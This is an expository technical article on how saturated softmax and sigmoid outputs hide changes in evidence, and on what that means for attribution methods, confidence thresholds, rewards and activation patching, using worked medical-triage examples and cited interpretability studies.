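# How Saturated Outputs Hide What Drives Confident Model Decisions

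## How a confident output goes flat while its evidence still varies

Many AI systems choose one answer from a fixed list. An image classifier picks a label, and a language model picks the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. These systems usually give every possible answer a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. When a system is confident, the probability of its top answer is close to 1 and has almost no room to rise. The evidence for that answer can then grow or shrink a good deal while the probability barely changes, which researchers call saturation.

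Saturation matters because people use the output value for more than picking the answer. Attribution methods measure how much it changes when part of the input is removed, to find which parts affected the answer. Confidence monitors compare it with a threshold to decide which outputs a person should check. Some training methods base a model's reward on it.

An output can be flat for three reasons. The function that turns scores into probabilities compresses large scores. The input may contain the same evidence twice, so removing one copy doesn't change the output. A training method that samples several answers and marks each one right or wrong may give them all the same mark. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

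### Scores, probabilities and log-odds

A neural network that chooses among answers first computes a raw score for each, the logit, which may be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the list of logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With $o_j$ for the logit of answer $j$ and $p_j$ for its probability,

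$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* works through an image classifier whose logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, which rank the classes in the same order as the logits.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. So a single logit means little by itself, and only the gaps between logits count. The gap between two named answers is their logit difference, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (natural logarithms throughout). Chicken leads cat by 1.2, which makes chicken $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable. The margin is the logit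 difference between the model's first and second choices, so it is also 1.2 for this image. (Dive into Deep Learning measures from the correct answer instead of the first choice, which makes the margin negative whenever the model is wrong.)

Log-odds compare an answer with all its alternatives together. An answer with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$ and log-odds of $\log(p/(1-p))$. For chicken the odds are 0.69 to 0.31 and the log-odds about 0.80. That is less than the margin of 1.2, because the dog counts against the chicken as well as the cat. When there are only two possible answers the discrepancy disappears: the log-odds of the first choice, its margin and its logit difference from the other answer are all the same number. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that takes log-odds $z$ to a probability:

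$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer's log-odds change one for one with its own logit, however many answers there are. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how the language model Llama-2 suppresses an answer that its instructions forbid, gives a short proof. The odds of an answer are the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Raising the answer's logit by $c$ while the others stay fixed multiplies the odds by $e^c$, which adds $c$ to the log-odds.

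### Compression by the output function

Suppose a medical triage model reads a patient's note and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient needs immediate care. Two findings in the note point to yes, a blood pressure of 68/40 and cold, clammy skin. The rest of the note gives log-odds of 1.1, and each finding adds 1.7, so the log-odds are 2.8 with one finding and 4.5 with both. The sigmoid turns these three values into probabilities of 0.750, 0.943 and 0.989. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses the drop from 4.5 to 2.8 to illustrate saturation in models that return probabilities over fixed answers without writing any text. The starting value of 1.1 follows if both findings have equal weight.

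Removing one finding from the full note lowers the log-odds by 1.7 but the probability by only 0.046. Adding the same finding to a note that has neither finding raises the probability by 0.192, about four times as much. The model gives the finding the same weight in both cases. Its presence multiplies the odds by about 5.5, from 3 to 1 to 16 to 1 in the note that had neither, and from 16 to 1 to 90 to 1 in the full note. The changes in probability differ only because the finding acts on different parts of the sigmoid, which is flatter near 1.

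The slope of the curve gives the general rule. Differentiating the sigmoid with respect to $z$,

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p)$$

since $1/(1+e^{-z})$ is $p$ and $e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})$ is $1-p$. The slope is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. In the triage example it is 0.187 with neither finding, 0.054 with one and 0.011 with both. A small push on the log-odds thus moves the probability about seventeen times less at the full note than at the bare one.

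Taking the logarithm of the probability looks like a natural repair, but it does not help at this end of the scale. By the chain rule the slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$:

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

The slope of $\log p$ with respect to the logit is $1-p$, which also shrinks to zero as $p$ nears 1. The same expression appears in classifier training, where the usual loss is $-\log p$ for the correct answer. Dive into Deep Learning derives the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits as prediction minus target. For the correct answer's own logit that is $p - 1$, so $\log p$ rises at rate $1-p$, however many answers there are. Removing one finding from the full triage note lowers the log-probability by 0.048, nearly the same as the 0.046 drop in probability. Log-probability is more responsive when $p$ is near 0, because $1-p$ is then close to 1.

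Wang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the answer's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. That is less than one percentage point, and about 0.01 in log-probability, but it requires the answer's logit to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed. They argue that such a large logit change also means a large difference in the network's internal activations, which someone studying the mechanism would want to detect.

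The probability still contains this information in its distance from 1. The second finding cuts the chance of "no" from 0.057 to 0.011, or from about one in 17 to one in 91. Subtracting one probability near 1 from the other makes this change look small, but dividing their distances from 1 shows that it is fivefold.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, justifies adding the cues in log-odds. Suppose a piece of evidence turns up with probability $a$ if yes is true and with probability $b$ if it is false. Wang and colleagues show that this evidence adds $\log(a/b)$ to the log-odds of yes, whatever they were before, and that the contributions of independent pieces sum. Real networks follow this only approximately. The same study split the smallest Llama-2 chat model into 1,057 components and swapped some of them for their counterparts from a run on another prompt.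 The effects of single swaps summed to nearly the joint effect when few components were swapped, but the joint effect exceeded the sum when more were swapped.

Training tends to drive models into the flat region because a wider margin always lowers the loss, even after the correct answer has taken the lead. Dive into Deep Learning notes that when a simple linear classifier already gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by a factor above 1 widens every margin and pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing any decision. Saturation is ordinary in the decision models that Delaunay audited, where the top probability often exceeds 0.95.

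### Redundant evidence

In a second version of the triage note, the two cues record the same fact. One line gives the blood pressure as 68/40, and another describes the patient as severely hypotensive, meaning that the blood pressure is dangerously low. Either line alone raises the log-odds from 1.1 to 4.5, and adding the other leaves them at 4.5.

| Cues in the note | Log-odds, cues add | Probability | Log-odds, either cue suffices | Probability |
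|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 | 0.750 | 1.1 | 0.750 |
| One | 2.8 | 0.943 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Both | 4.5 | 0.989 | 4.5 | 0.989 |

Deleting one of the two lines leaves the probability at 0.989 and the log-odds at 4.5. Changing the scale can't reveal an effect, because two equal outputs stay equal under any function. But the low blood pressure does drive the answer, since deleting both lines lowers the log-odds by 3.4 and the probability by 0.239, the same drops as when both findings were deleted in the earlier version. The two versions of the example differ only in the row where one cue is present, so to tell them apart, an investigator has to run the model on a note with a single cue and read the result in log-odds.

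*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) discusses both problems separately. It illustrates redundancy with a toy network that has two inputs and no softmax or sigmoid. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1, then stays there. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, and the slope of the output is also zero.

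To illustrate compression, they use a sigmoid whose logit is the sum of two inputs, and divide the output's rise above its starting value of 0.5 between those inputs. With inputs of 50 and 0, the first input gets all the credit, 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, each gets 0.25, so the first input contributes twice as much to the logit as before but receives half the credit. They address this by computing contributions to the logit instead of the output. That would not help with the toy network, so there they compare each input with a reference value.

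Much of the literature uses the same words for both causes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as "the flattening of the model's output around the input", which covers either one. Delaunay calls the cues in the 4.5-to-2.8 example redundant, although losing one still lowers the log-odds by 1.7. The cues seem to overlap in probability, where the first adds 0.192 and the second only 0.046, but the overlap disappears on the log-odds scale.

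Scores inside a large network can level off well before the softmax. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, brightened thirty random photographs in steps from black to normal intensity and recorded the probability an image classifier gave to each one's final top label. The probability levelled off for every photograph, in most cases by a fifth of normal brightness, even when its final value was well short of 1. The logit of the top label and the activations of the layers in between also levelled off. This is nearer to redundant evidence than to compression, because past a certain point more brightness added little to any score in the network. Using the logit instead of the probability would therefore not have restored the slope.

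Most real inputs probably mix the two. Suppose the log-odds were 4.0 with either line about blood pressure and 4.5 with both. Deleting one line would then lower the log-odds by 0.5 and the probability by 0.007. The drop in log-odds is much easier to detect, but it is still far smaller than the 2.9 that the same line adds to a note with neither.

### Attribution and monitoring on a flat output

An attribution method scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Leave-one-out, the simplest, deletes one feature and records the change in the output, so compression shrinks its scores and redundancy sets them to zero. Some methods use log-probabilities instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) divides the probability of the model's response with a prompt token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability of the same response without it, and scores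 the token by the logarithm of that ratio. In the first triage example, this kind of score is 0.048 for either finding.

Other methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input, but a slope near zero can mislead. The 2016 brightness study includes a photograph that the classifier labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938. The pixels with the steepest slopes were mostly above and to the left of the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly to 0.9966.

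Researchers were explaining logits before saturation became a stated concern. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used class scores from before the softmax in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explaining that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In 2016, the brightness study explicitly addressed saturation with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Saturation also helped motivate two papers in 2017, the one by Shrikumar and colleagues on DeepLIFT and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, which made the axiomatic case for Integrated Gradients.

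A confidence monitor uses a confidence score to decide whether to accept an output, flag it or pass it to a person. That score is often the top probability in another form. Delaunay found that the "confidence" field returned by Ollama, a program for running models locally, was the top probability rescaled so that an even split scores 0 and certainty scores 1. For a yes-or-no question with top probability $p$, the score is $2p-1$, which gives 0.98 for the full triage note and 0.89 for the note with one finding.

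Stretching a score in this way keeps the cases in the same order, and so does converting it to log-odds when the question has two answers. Compression therefore crowds such cases together but does not make a monitor rank them wrongly. A threshold of 0.9 on the probability passes both the triage note with one finding and the note with two, and a probability rounded to the nearest tenth cannot separate 99% from 99.9999%. No threshold can detect redundancy, however, because the probability is 0.989 whether the low blood pressure appears in the note once or twice. Deleting one line that reports it would lower the probability to 0.750 only if the finding appears once.

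### Rewards, and sampled outcomes that all agree

In reinforcement learning, a training procedure adjusts a model (the policy) so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. Some procedures base the reward on the probability that the model gives to a known correct answer, so the reward is compressed as that probability approaches 1. A passage of reasoning that raises the answer's log-odds from 1.1 to 2.8 adds 0.192 to the reward, while one that raises them by the same amount, from 2.8 to 4.5, adds only 0.046.

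Other procedures don't use the probability. They sample several responses to one prompt, give each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and reinforce the responses that scored higher than the rest of their group. If every response is right, none scored higher than the others, so this zero-variance group provides no signal. For a policy that answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that eight independent samples are all right is $p^8$, or about 10%, 62% and 92% at the three probabilities in the triage example.

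Confidence makes identical rewards within a group more common, but the flatness comes from the sample, not from any function applied to it. A policy that is right three times in four will sometimes produce eight correct answers in a row, even though a ninth might well have been wrong. Converting the rewards to log-odds would not help, since they are all exactly 1, but drawing more samples might. Eight wrong answers to a hard problem also leave the group with no signal, even if the policy was far from certain of any of them.

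## The view that the probability is the right thing to explain

The simplest response to saturation is to keep explaining the probability, even where it is nearly flat. People and programs act on the probability, so on this view an explanation should account for changes in it. If removing a feature barely changes the probability, the correct score for that feature is close to zero.

### What users act on

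A language model that samples its output draws each possible answer in proportion to its probability. Suppose the triage model worked this way and ran 10,000 times on each version of the note with two separate findings. It would answer "no" about 2,500 times with neither finding, 570 times with one and 110 times with both. Adding the first finding prevents more than 1,900 "no" answers, while adding the second prevents about 460. Each finding adds the same 1.7 to the log-odds, but the change in probability exactly matches the difference in "no" answers, which matters to anyone who has to deal with the resulting mistakes.

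Expected cost works the same way. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give the example of a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the disease has probability $p$, the biopsy has an expected value of $p$, so the physician should perform it whenever $p$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Because this expected value is linear in $p$, an increase of 0.05 in probability is worth as much near 1 as near 0.5, whereas an increase of one unit in log-odds is worth far less near 1. Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves such decisions. Their framework doesn't settle which output an attribution method should use, but it supports the premise that the decision comes first.

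Many systems apply a threshold, and there an explanation of the score can differ from an explanation of the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a case with three features, each 0 or 1, and a system that acts when this score is at least 1:

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

With all three features present, the score is 22. $A_3$ has the largest Shapley value (its average effect when added to every subset of the others), at 10 against 6 for each of the other two. Yet $A_3$ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. Reversing the decision requires removing both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

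This argument can also be used against explaining the probability. If the action is what matters, then we should explain the action, and the probability is only another intermediate score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a lender may accept an applicant with a high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough.

In the triage example, suppose the hospital acts when the probability is at least 0.9. Removing either finding from the full note leaves 0.943 and the same action, while removing both leaves 0.750 and changes the action. With a threshold of 0.95, removing either finding is enough to change it. The results are the same in log-odds, where the thresholds become 2.2 and 2.9, because the conversion preserves order. So a user with a fixed threshold can use either probability or log-odds, but the choice matters to users who care about amounts, such as how often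 an answer occurs or its average cost.

### Flatness as a finding about necessity

Deleting one feature and recording the change tests whether that feature was necessary. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) calls a feature a "but-for cause" if changing it alone changes the model's output. Its example is a model that outputs 1 when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. With all three inputs at 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves 0.2 and flips the output, but setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves 0.5 and doesn't. A score of zero for $x_2$ is therefore correct for this input, although $x_2$ would become a but-for cause if $x_3$ were already 0.

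In the triage note where the low blood pressure appears twice, a zero for each line is correct in the same sense. Someone deciding whether the hospital's form could drop one of the two lines needs this answer, and a method that gave both lines large scores could mislead them. Mothilal and colleagues found such mismatches on real data. They examined the three features that LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, ranked highest for predictions about income and credit. On two of their three datasets, they found more ways to reverse the predictions by changing other features than by changing any of those three.

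Compression supports this defence less than redundancy does. Removing one of two separate findings raises the chance of "no" from 0.011 to 0.057, and whether that change is negligible depends on the loss from a "no". If a missed emergency means a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss rises from 11 units to 57. Anyone who defends the probability by appealing to expected loss can't also dismiss every change in probability near 1 as negligible.

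### Raw logits and normalized probabilities

Explaining a raw logit would avoid the compression, but a raw logit can rise while the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, the image classifier has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, and adding 5 to each leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logit plus 5 | Exponential | Probability |
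|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | 7.2 | 1,339.4 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 200.3 | 0.10 |

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by about 148, so the probabilities don't change. An attribution of chicken's raw logit would still credit 5 units to whatever part of the network caused the rise. Attributing the raw logit can also miss a change in probability. Subtracting 5 from the cat and dog logits alone leaves chicken's logit at 2.2 but raises its probability from 0.69 to 0.997.

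*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, partly by converting a model's internal state after each layer into scores, or logits, for every token in the vocabulary. In the open model Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 31 raises the logits of all tokens uniformly, without changing the probabilities.

They give three reasons for reading normalized probabilities beside logits:

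- Probabilities give insight into where an answer ranks in the whole vocabulary, which matters because a model that generates greedily always writes the top-ranked token.
- They put models on a common scale from 0 to 1, although the models' logits may differ in size.
- They separate a rise in one particular answer from a general rise like the one at layer 31.

These reasons are strong objections to explaining a lone raw logit. They apply only partly to a logit difference, which, like the probability, doesn't change when all the logits rise equally. But a logit difference ignores every output other than the two named answers. If A's logit is 3 higher than B's, A is about twenty times as probable as B, but the probabilities could be 0.95 and 0.047 or 0.02 and 0.001. In the second case, the model will usually write something else. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Olmo put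 nearly all its probability on the letter it chose when the prompt included three solved examples, but not when it included none, although its accuracy in choosing among the four letters was similar.

Log-odds avoid all three objections because they count every alternative and follow directly from the probability. But Delaunay found that they caused errors on rules that need two cues together. Slight run-to-run noise in a probability near 1 also becomes much larger in log-odds.

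Wiegreffe and colleagues reported logits as well as probabilities. A logit can show that a component pushes an answer below the average, which is hard to see once the probability is near 0. The contributions of components also add up in logits.

### The Attribution Contract experiment

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of score matters in practice. The "contract" is a list of five choices that an attribution depends on: the score to explain, what stays fixed, which output is in question, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", while "black" accounts for its meaning. Either can be the right attribution for "noir", depending on whether the question is about the next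 word or about the prompt.

Nguyen then changed the score and kept the other four choices fixed. The model, OLMoE-1B-7B, answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Integrated Gradients, with an all-zero baseline, attributed each generated token's logit, log-probability and probability to the prompt tokens. The table compares the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

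| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The weakest agreement is between log-probability and probability, which is odd at first sight, because these two always put the possible answers in the same order. The gradients explain it. With $o_y$ for the logit of the generated token and $\nabla$ for the slope with respect to the input,

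$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla o_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla o_j, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

The log-probability subtracts the input's average effect on all the logits, so a prompt token that raises every logit equally gets no credit, though it would if we explained the logit. Explaining the probability instead multiplies every slope of the log-probability by $p_y$, which can't change the ranking of prompt tokens at any single point. But $p_y$ varies along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the output token is already likely, and this can change the ranking of the totals.

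The experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from saturation, because it covers one attribution method, one model and short answers, and doesn't single out confident predictions. Some of the disagreement may also come from numerical error. Integrated Gradients should produce scores that add up to the total change in the output, but OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the gradients don't capture the jumps in the output when that selection changes. In a test on 60 of the questions, the sums were off by a median of 47% of the total change, even with 200 steps along the path. The rankings were still informative, beating random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test.

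Nguyen concludes that one can judge an attribution method only together with its contract, and doesn't recommend any particular score. This supports explaining the probability only when someone wants to know about the probability. It equally supports explaining the log-odds when someone asks about them and says so explicitly.

### What a row of near-zeros leaves unanswered

Critics of explaining the probability can accept that a flat response is a true finding about necessity but still object that necessity is only one causal question. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces tests of this kind to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them. Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, as with redundant evidence, a test that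 removes them one at a time misses them all.

One of Delaunay's triage notes shows the practical result. It describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01. The five largest drops came from deleting "minutes" (0.008), "droop" (0.007), "glasses" and "arrived" (0.005 each) and "insistence" (0.004). "Glasses" refers to the man's reading glasses, and "slurred" isn't among the five. The model didn't need any one of these words, but a doctor who asks what it relied on learns almost nothing from the list and may conclude that the reading glasses mattered.

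Converting these drops to log-odds wouldn't correct the ranking. Every deletion starts from the same probability, 0.987, so the order would stay the same, with "minutes" scoring about 0.49 and "glasses" about 0.33.

A sufficiency test instead shows whether a cue can produce the answer when the other evidence is missing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes both tests for components inside a network. Copying a component's activation from a run on an altered prompt into a normal run shows whether the component is necessary. Copying its activation from the normal run into the altered one shows whether it is sufficient. If either of two components can produce the output alone, the necessity test detects neither and the sufficiency test detects both. If the output requires both components, the results are reversed.

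*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines necessity and sufficiency as frequencies. The probability of sufficiency is how often the model gives the answer when the factor is present, and the probability of necessity is how often the factor is present when the model gives the answer. Suppose that the hospital acts at a probability of 0.9, and that notes with neither line about low blood pressure, only the first, only the second, and both are equally common. The first line then has a probability of sufficiency of 1 and a probability of necessity of 2/3, even though deleting it from the full note has no effect. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) recounts a result that, under one common definition, each term in a feature's Shapley value measures how sufficient the feature is for a particular subset. A feature can therefore correctly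 receive a high Shapley value even when deleting it has no effect.

Both sides have reason to distrust a raw logit on its own. Both can also accept that a near-zero effect from a single deletion shows the deleted part wasn't necessary, but not that it had no influence. They can agree that anyone reporting an attribution should name the score it explains, and perhaps use more than one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run. They consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a finished account of how a network does a task, because getting the answer right is what matters there. They prefer a continuous measure for finding the components, since many contribute to an answer but can't change it alone.

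## The view that evidence should be read in log-odds or logit differences

Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds but not in probability. This is a reason to use log-odds when asking how strongly each part of an input supported an answer, rather than how often the answer will be wrong. Many researchers who trace a language model's answers to its internal components accept some version of this argument, though they usually measure the logit difference between two named answers instead of the log-odds.

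### Why evidence adds in log-odds

The rule that a finding adds $\log(a/b)$ to the log-odds, where $a$ and $b$ are its probabilities when "yes" is true and when it is false, comes from dividing Bayes' rule for "yes" by Bayes' rule for "no". With $p$ for the probability of "yes" before the finding and $p'$ for the probability after it, the shared denominator cancels:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

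Statisticians call $a/b$ the Bayes factor and its logarithm the log Bayes factor. In the triage model, clammy skin adds 1.7 to the log-odds. On this reading, the model treats clammy skin as about 5.5 times as common among patients who need immediate care as among the rest.

The sum is correct only if the findings are independent both among patients who need immediate care and among those who don't. Two lines that report the same blood pressure fail this condition, so using log-odds can't correct for redundancy.

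Log-probability is no substitute for log-odds because, like probability, it hardly changes when the probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. Wang and colleagues point out that it does change substantially in the matching fall from 1% to 0.0001%, dropping by 9.21 while the probability drops by less than 0.01. Log-odds change by 9.22 in both cases.

### Log-odds, named rivals and margins

With more than two answers, there are several ways to measure how far one of them is ahead. The log-odds compare it with all the others together. Substituting the softmax formula gives

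$$\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} = \log\frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{j\neq y}e^{o_j}} = o_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{o_j}$$

The last term, the log-sum-exp of the other logits, behaves like a smooth maximum. With $K$ answers, it is between 0 and $\log(K-1)$ above the largest of those logits. The log-odds of the top answer are therefore at most its margin. They can fall short of the margin by up to 0.69 with three answers and 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000, but the gap is close to zero when one other answer has nearly all the remaining probability.

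Suppose the triage model now chooses among "immediate", "today" and "routine", and we add a fever to the note. The fever raises the logit of "today" by 1, lowers the logit of "routine" by 2, and leaves the logit of "immediate" unchanged.

| | Logits (immediate, today, routine) | Probability of "immediate" | Log-odds of "immediate" | Lead over "today" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fever | 4, 0, 2 | 0.867 | 1.87 | 4 | 2 |
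| With fever | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 2.69 | 3 | 3 |

The fever raises the log-odds of "immediate" by 0.81 and its margin over the second choice by 1. It raises the logit difference between "immediate" and "routine" by 2, but lowers the difference between "immediate" and "today" by 1. The two margins compare "immediate" with different answers, because the second choice is "routine" without the fever and "today" with it. The margin also doesn't show which answer is ahead, since it would still be 3 if "today" led by 3.

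Bayes' rule supports comparing an answer with one named rival more directly than it supports log-odds against all the other answers. If "immediate" is wrong, the right answer could be "today" or "routine", and how common a fever is among the remaining patients depends on the mix of the two. In a second note, other evidence has nearly ruled out "routine", and the logits are 4, 0 and −3. Adding the same fever changes them to 4, 1 and −5, which lowers the log-odds of "immediate" from 3.95 to 3.00. The fever raised those log-odds in the first note, yet in both notes it changes the lead over "today" by −1 and the lead over "routine" by +2. With three or more answers, a researcher must therefore choose between logit differences, which add exactly, and log-odds, which take every answer into account.

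### Activation patching

Researchers use these measures mainly in activation patching, an experiment that locates the parts of a network responsible for an answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal activations. The right answer is "Paris".
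2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. The right answer is now "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" back toward "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, or MLP layers, which process each token separately. With $LD$ for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the usual score is

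$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely. The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that only registers those facts has the same activation in both runs and scores 0. Heimersheim and Nanda note that pairing the English sentence with its Italian translation would instead show where the model represents the language.

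An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how the scale affects the result. They asked Llama-2 which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, and it gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. The instructions forbade the word "floor", but describing the assistant in them as "from California" cut this probability to 17.7% by activating attention heads that suppress forbidden words. The researchers then restored the most important components from the original run. The log-odds below are calculated from their probabilities.

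| Run | Probability of "California" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.963 | 3.26 |
| With "from California" | 0.177 | −1.54 |
| One head restored | 0.373 | −0.52 |
| Three heads restored | 0.599 | 0.40 |
| Three heads and four MLP layers restored | 0.943 | 2.81 |

Restoring the MLP layers adds 1.5 times as much as restoring the second and third heads when measured in probability, and 2.6 times as much in log-odds. Probability understates the MLP layers' contribution because they come last, when the answer is already likely. It also makes the repair look more complete, recovering 97% of the loss compared with 91% in log-odds.

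### How the metric changes what patching finds

Heimersheim and Nanda argue for logit differences because of how a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes its output. Each component adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the final total. If an attention head always raises the logit for "Mary" by 1 relative to "John", its measured effect on the logit difference is 1 whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the starting probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

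They illustrate the difference by patching GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower. The log-probability of the right answer levelled off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. The answer's rank jumped near layer 15 but reflected none of the other changes. They also note a weakness of the logit difference.

| Metric | Linear in the model's confidence | Ignores a rise common to both answers | Can reward a patch that only damages the model |
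|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probability | Not near 1 | No | No |
| Probability | No | No | No |
| Accuracy or rank | No | No | No |

The weakness arises because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the computation and leaves the two answers with equal logits raises the difference to 0 and scores 0.5 without restoring any knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers, which would expose the problem.

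Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of metric affects results on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Earlier work had concluded that the model retrieves a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. They corrupted the prompt either by swapping in another subject or by adding random noise to the subject's tokens. They then patched MLP layers five at a time at every token and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

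| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Probability makes the last subject token look far more important in both rows. The logit difference ranks the middle tokens first only in the noise row. That row is less reliable because Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, and because a noised prompt has no wrong answer of its own, so they used the one from the swapped prompt. The model also answered only 49% of these prompts correctly, so the experiment shows that the metric matters but doesn't isolate the effect of near-certain predictions.

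Zhang and Nanda's second experiment shows how a probability near zero can hide a component's effect. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Two of its attention heads lower the correct name's logit. After the names were swapped, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of 0.027. Patching one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the probability metric missed it, while the logit difference detected both. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original name fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric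 missed both heads.

Here the probability is flat near 0, where the log-probability would still respond. Near 1, where the model is already sure of an answer, patching in a component that supports that answer can hardly raise either the probability or the log-probability.

### Circuit research in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on circuits, which are sets of components that together produce some behaviour, has mostly continued to use the logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as generally recommended, for the same two reasons, control and linearity, and the book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as often more informative than one token's probability. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applied it to Gemma-2 9B and three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all somewhat larger than Zhang and Nanda's largest model, which had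 6 billion. The task was off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt teach the model to add one to every sum, so the ordinary sum is a natural competing answer.

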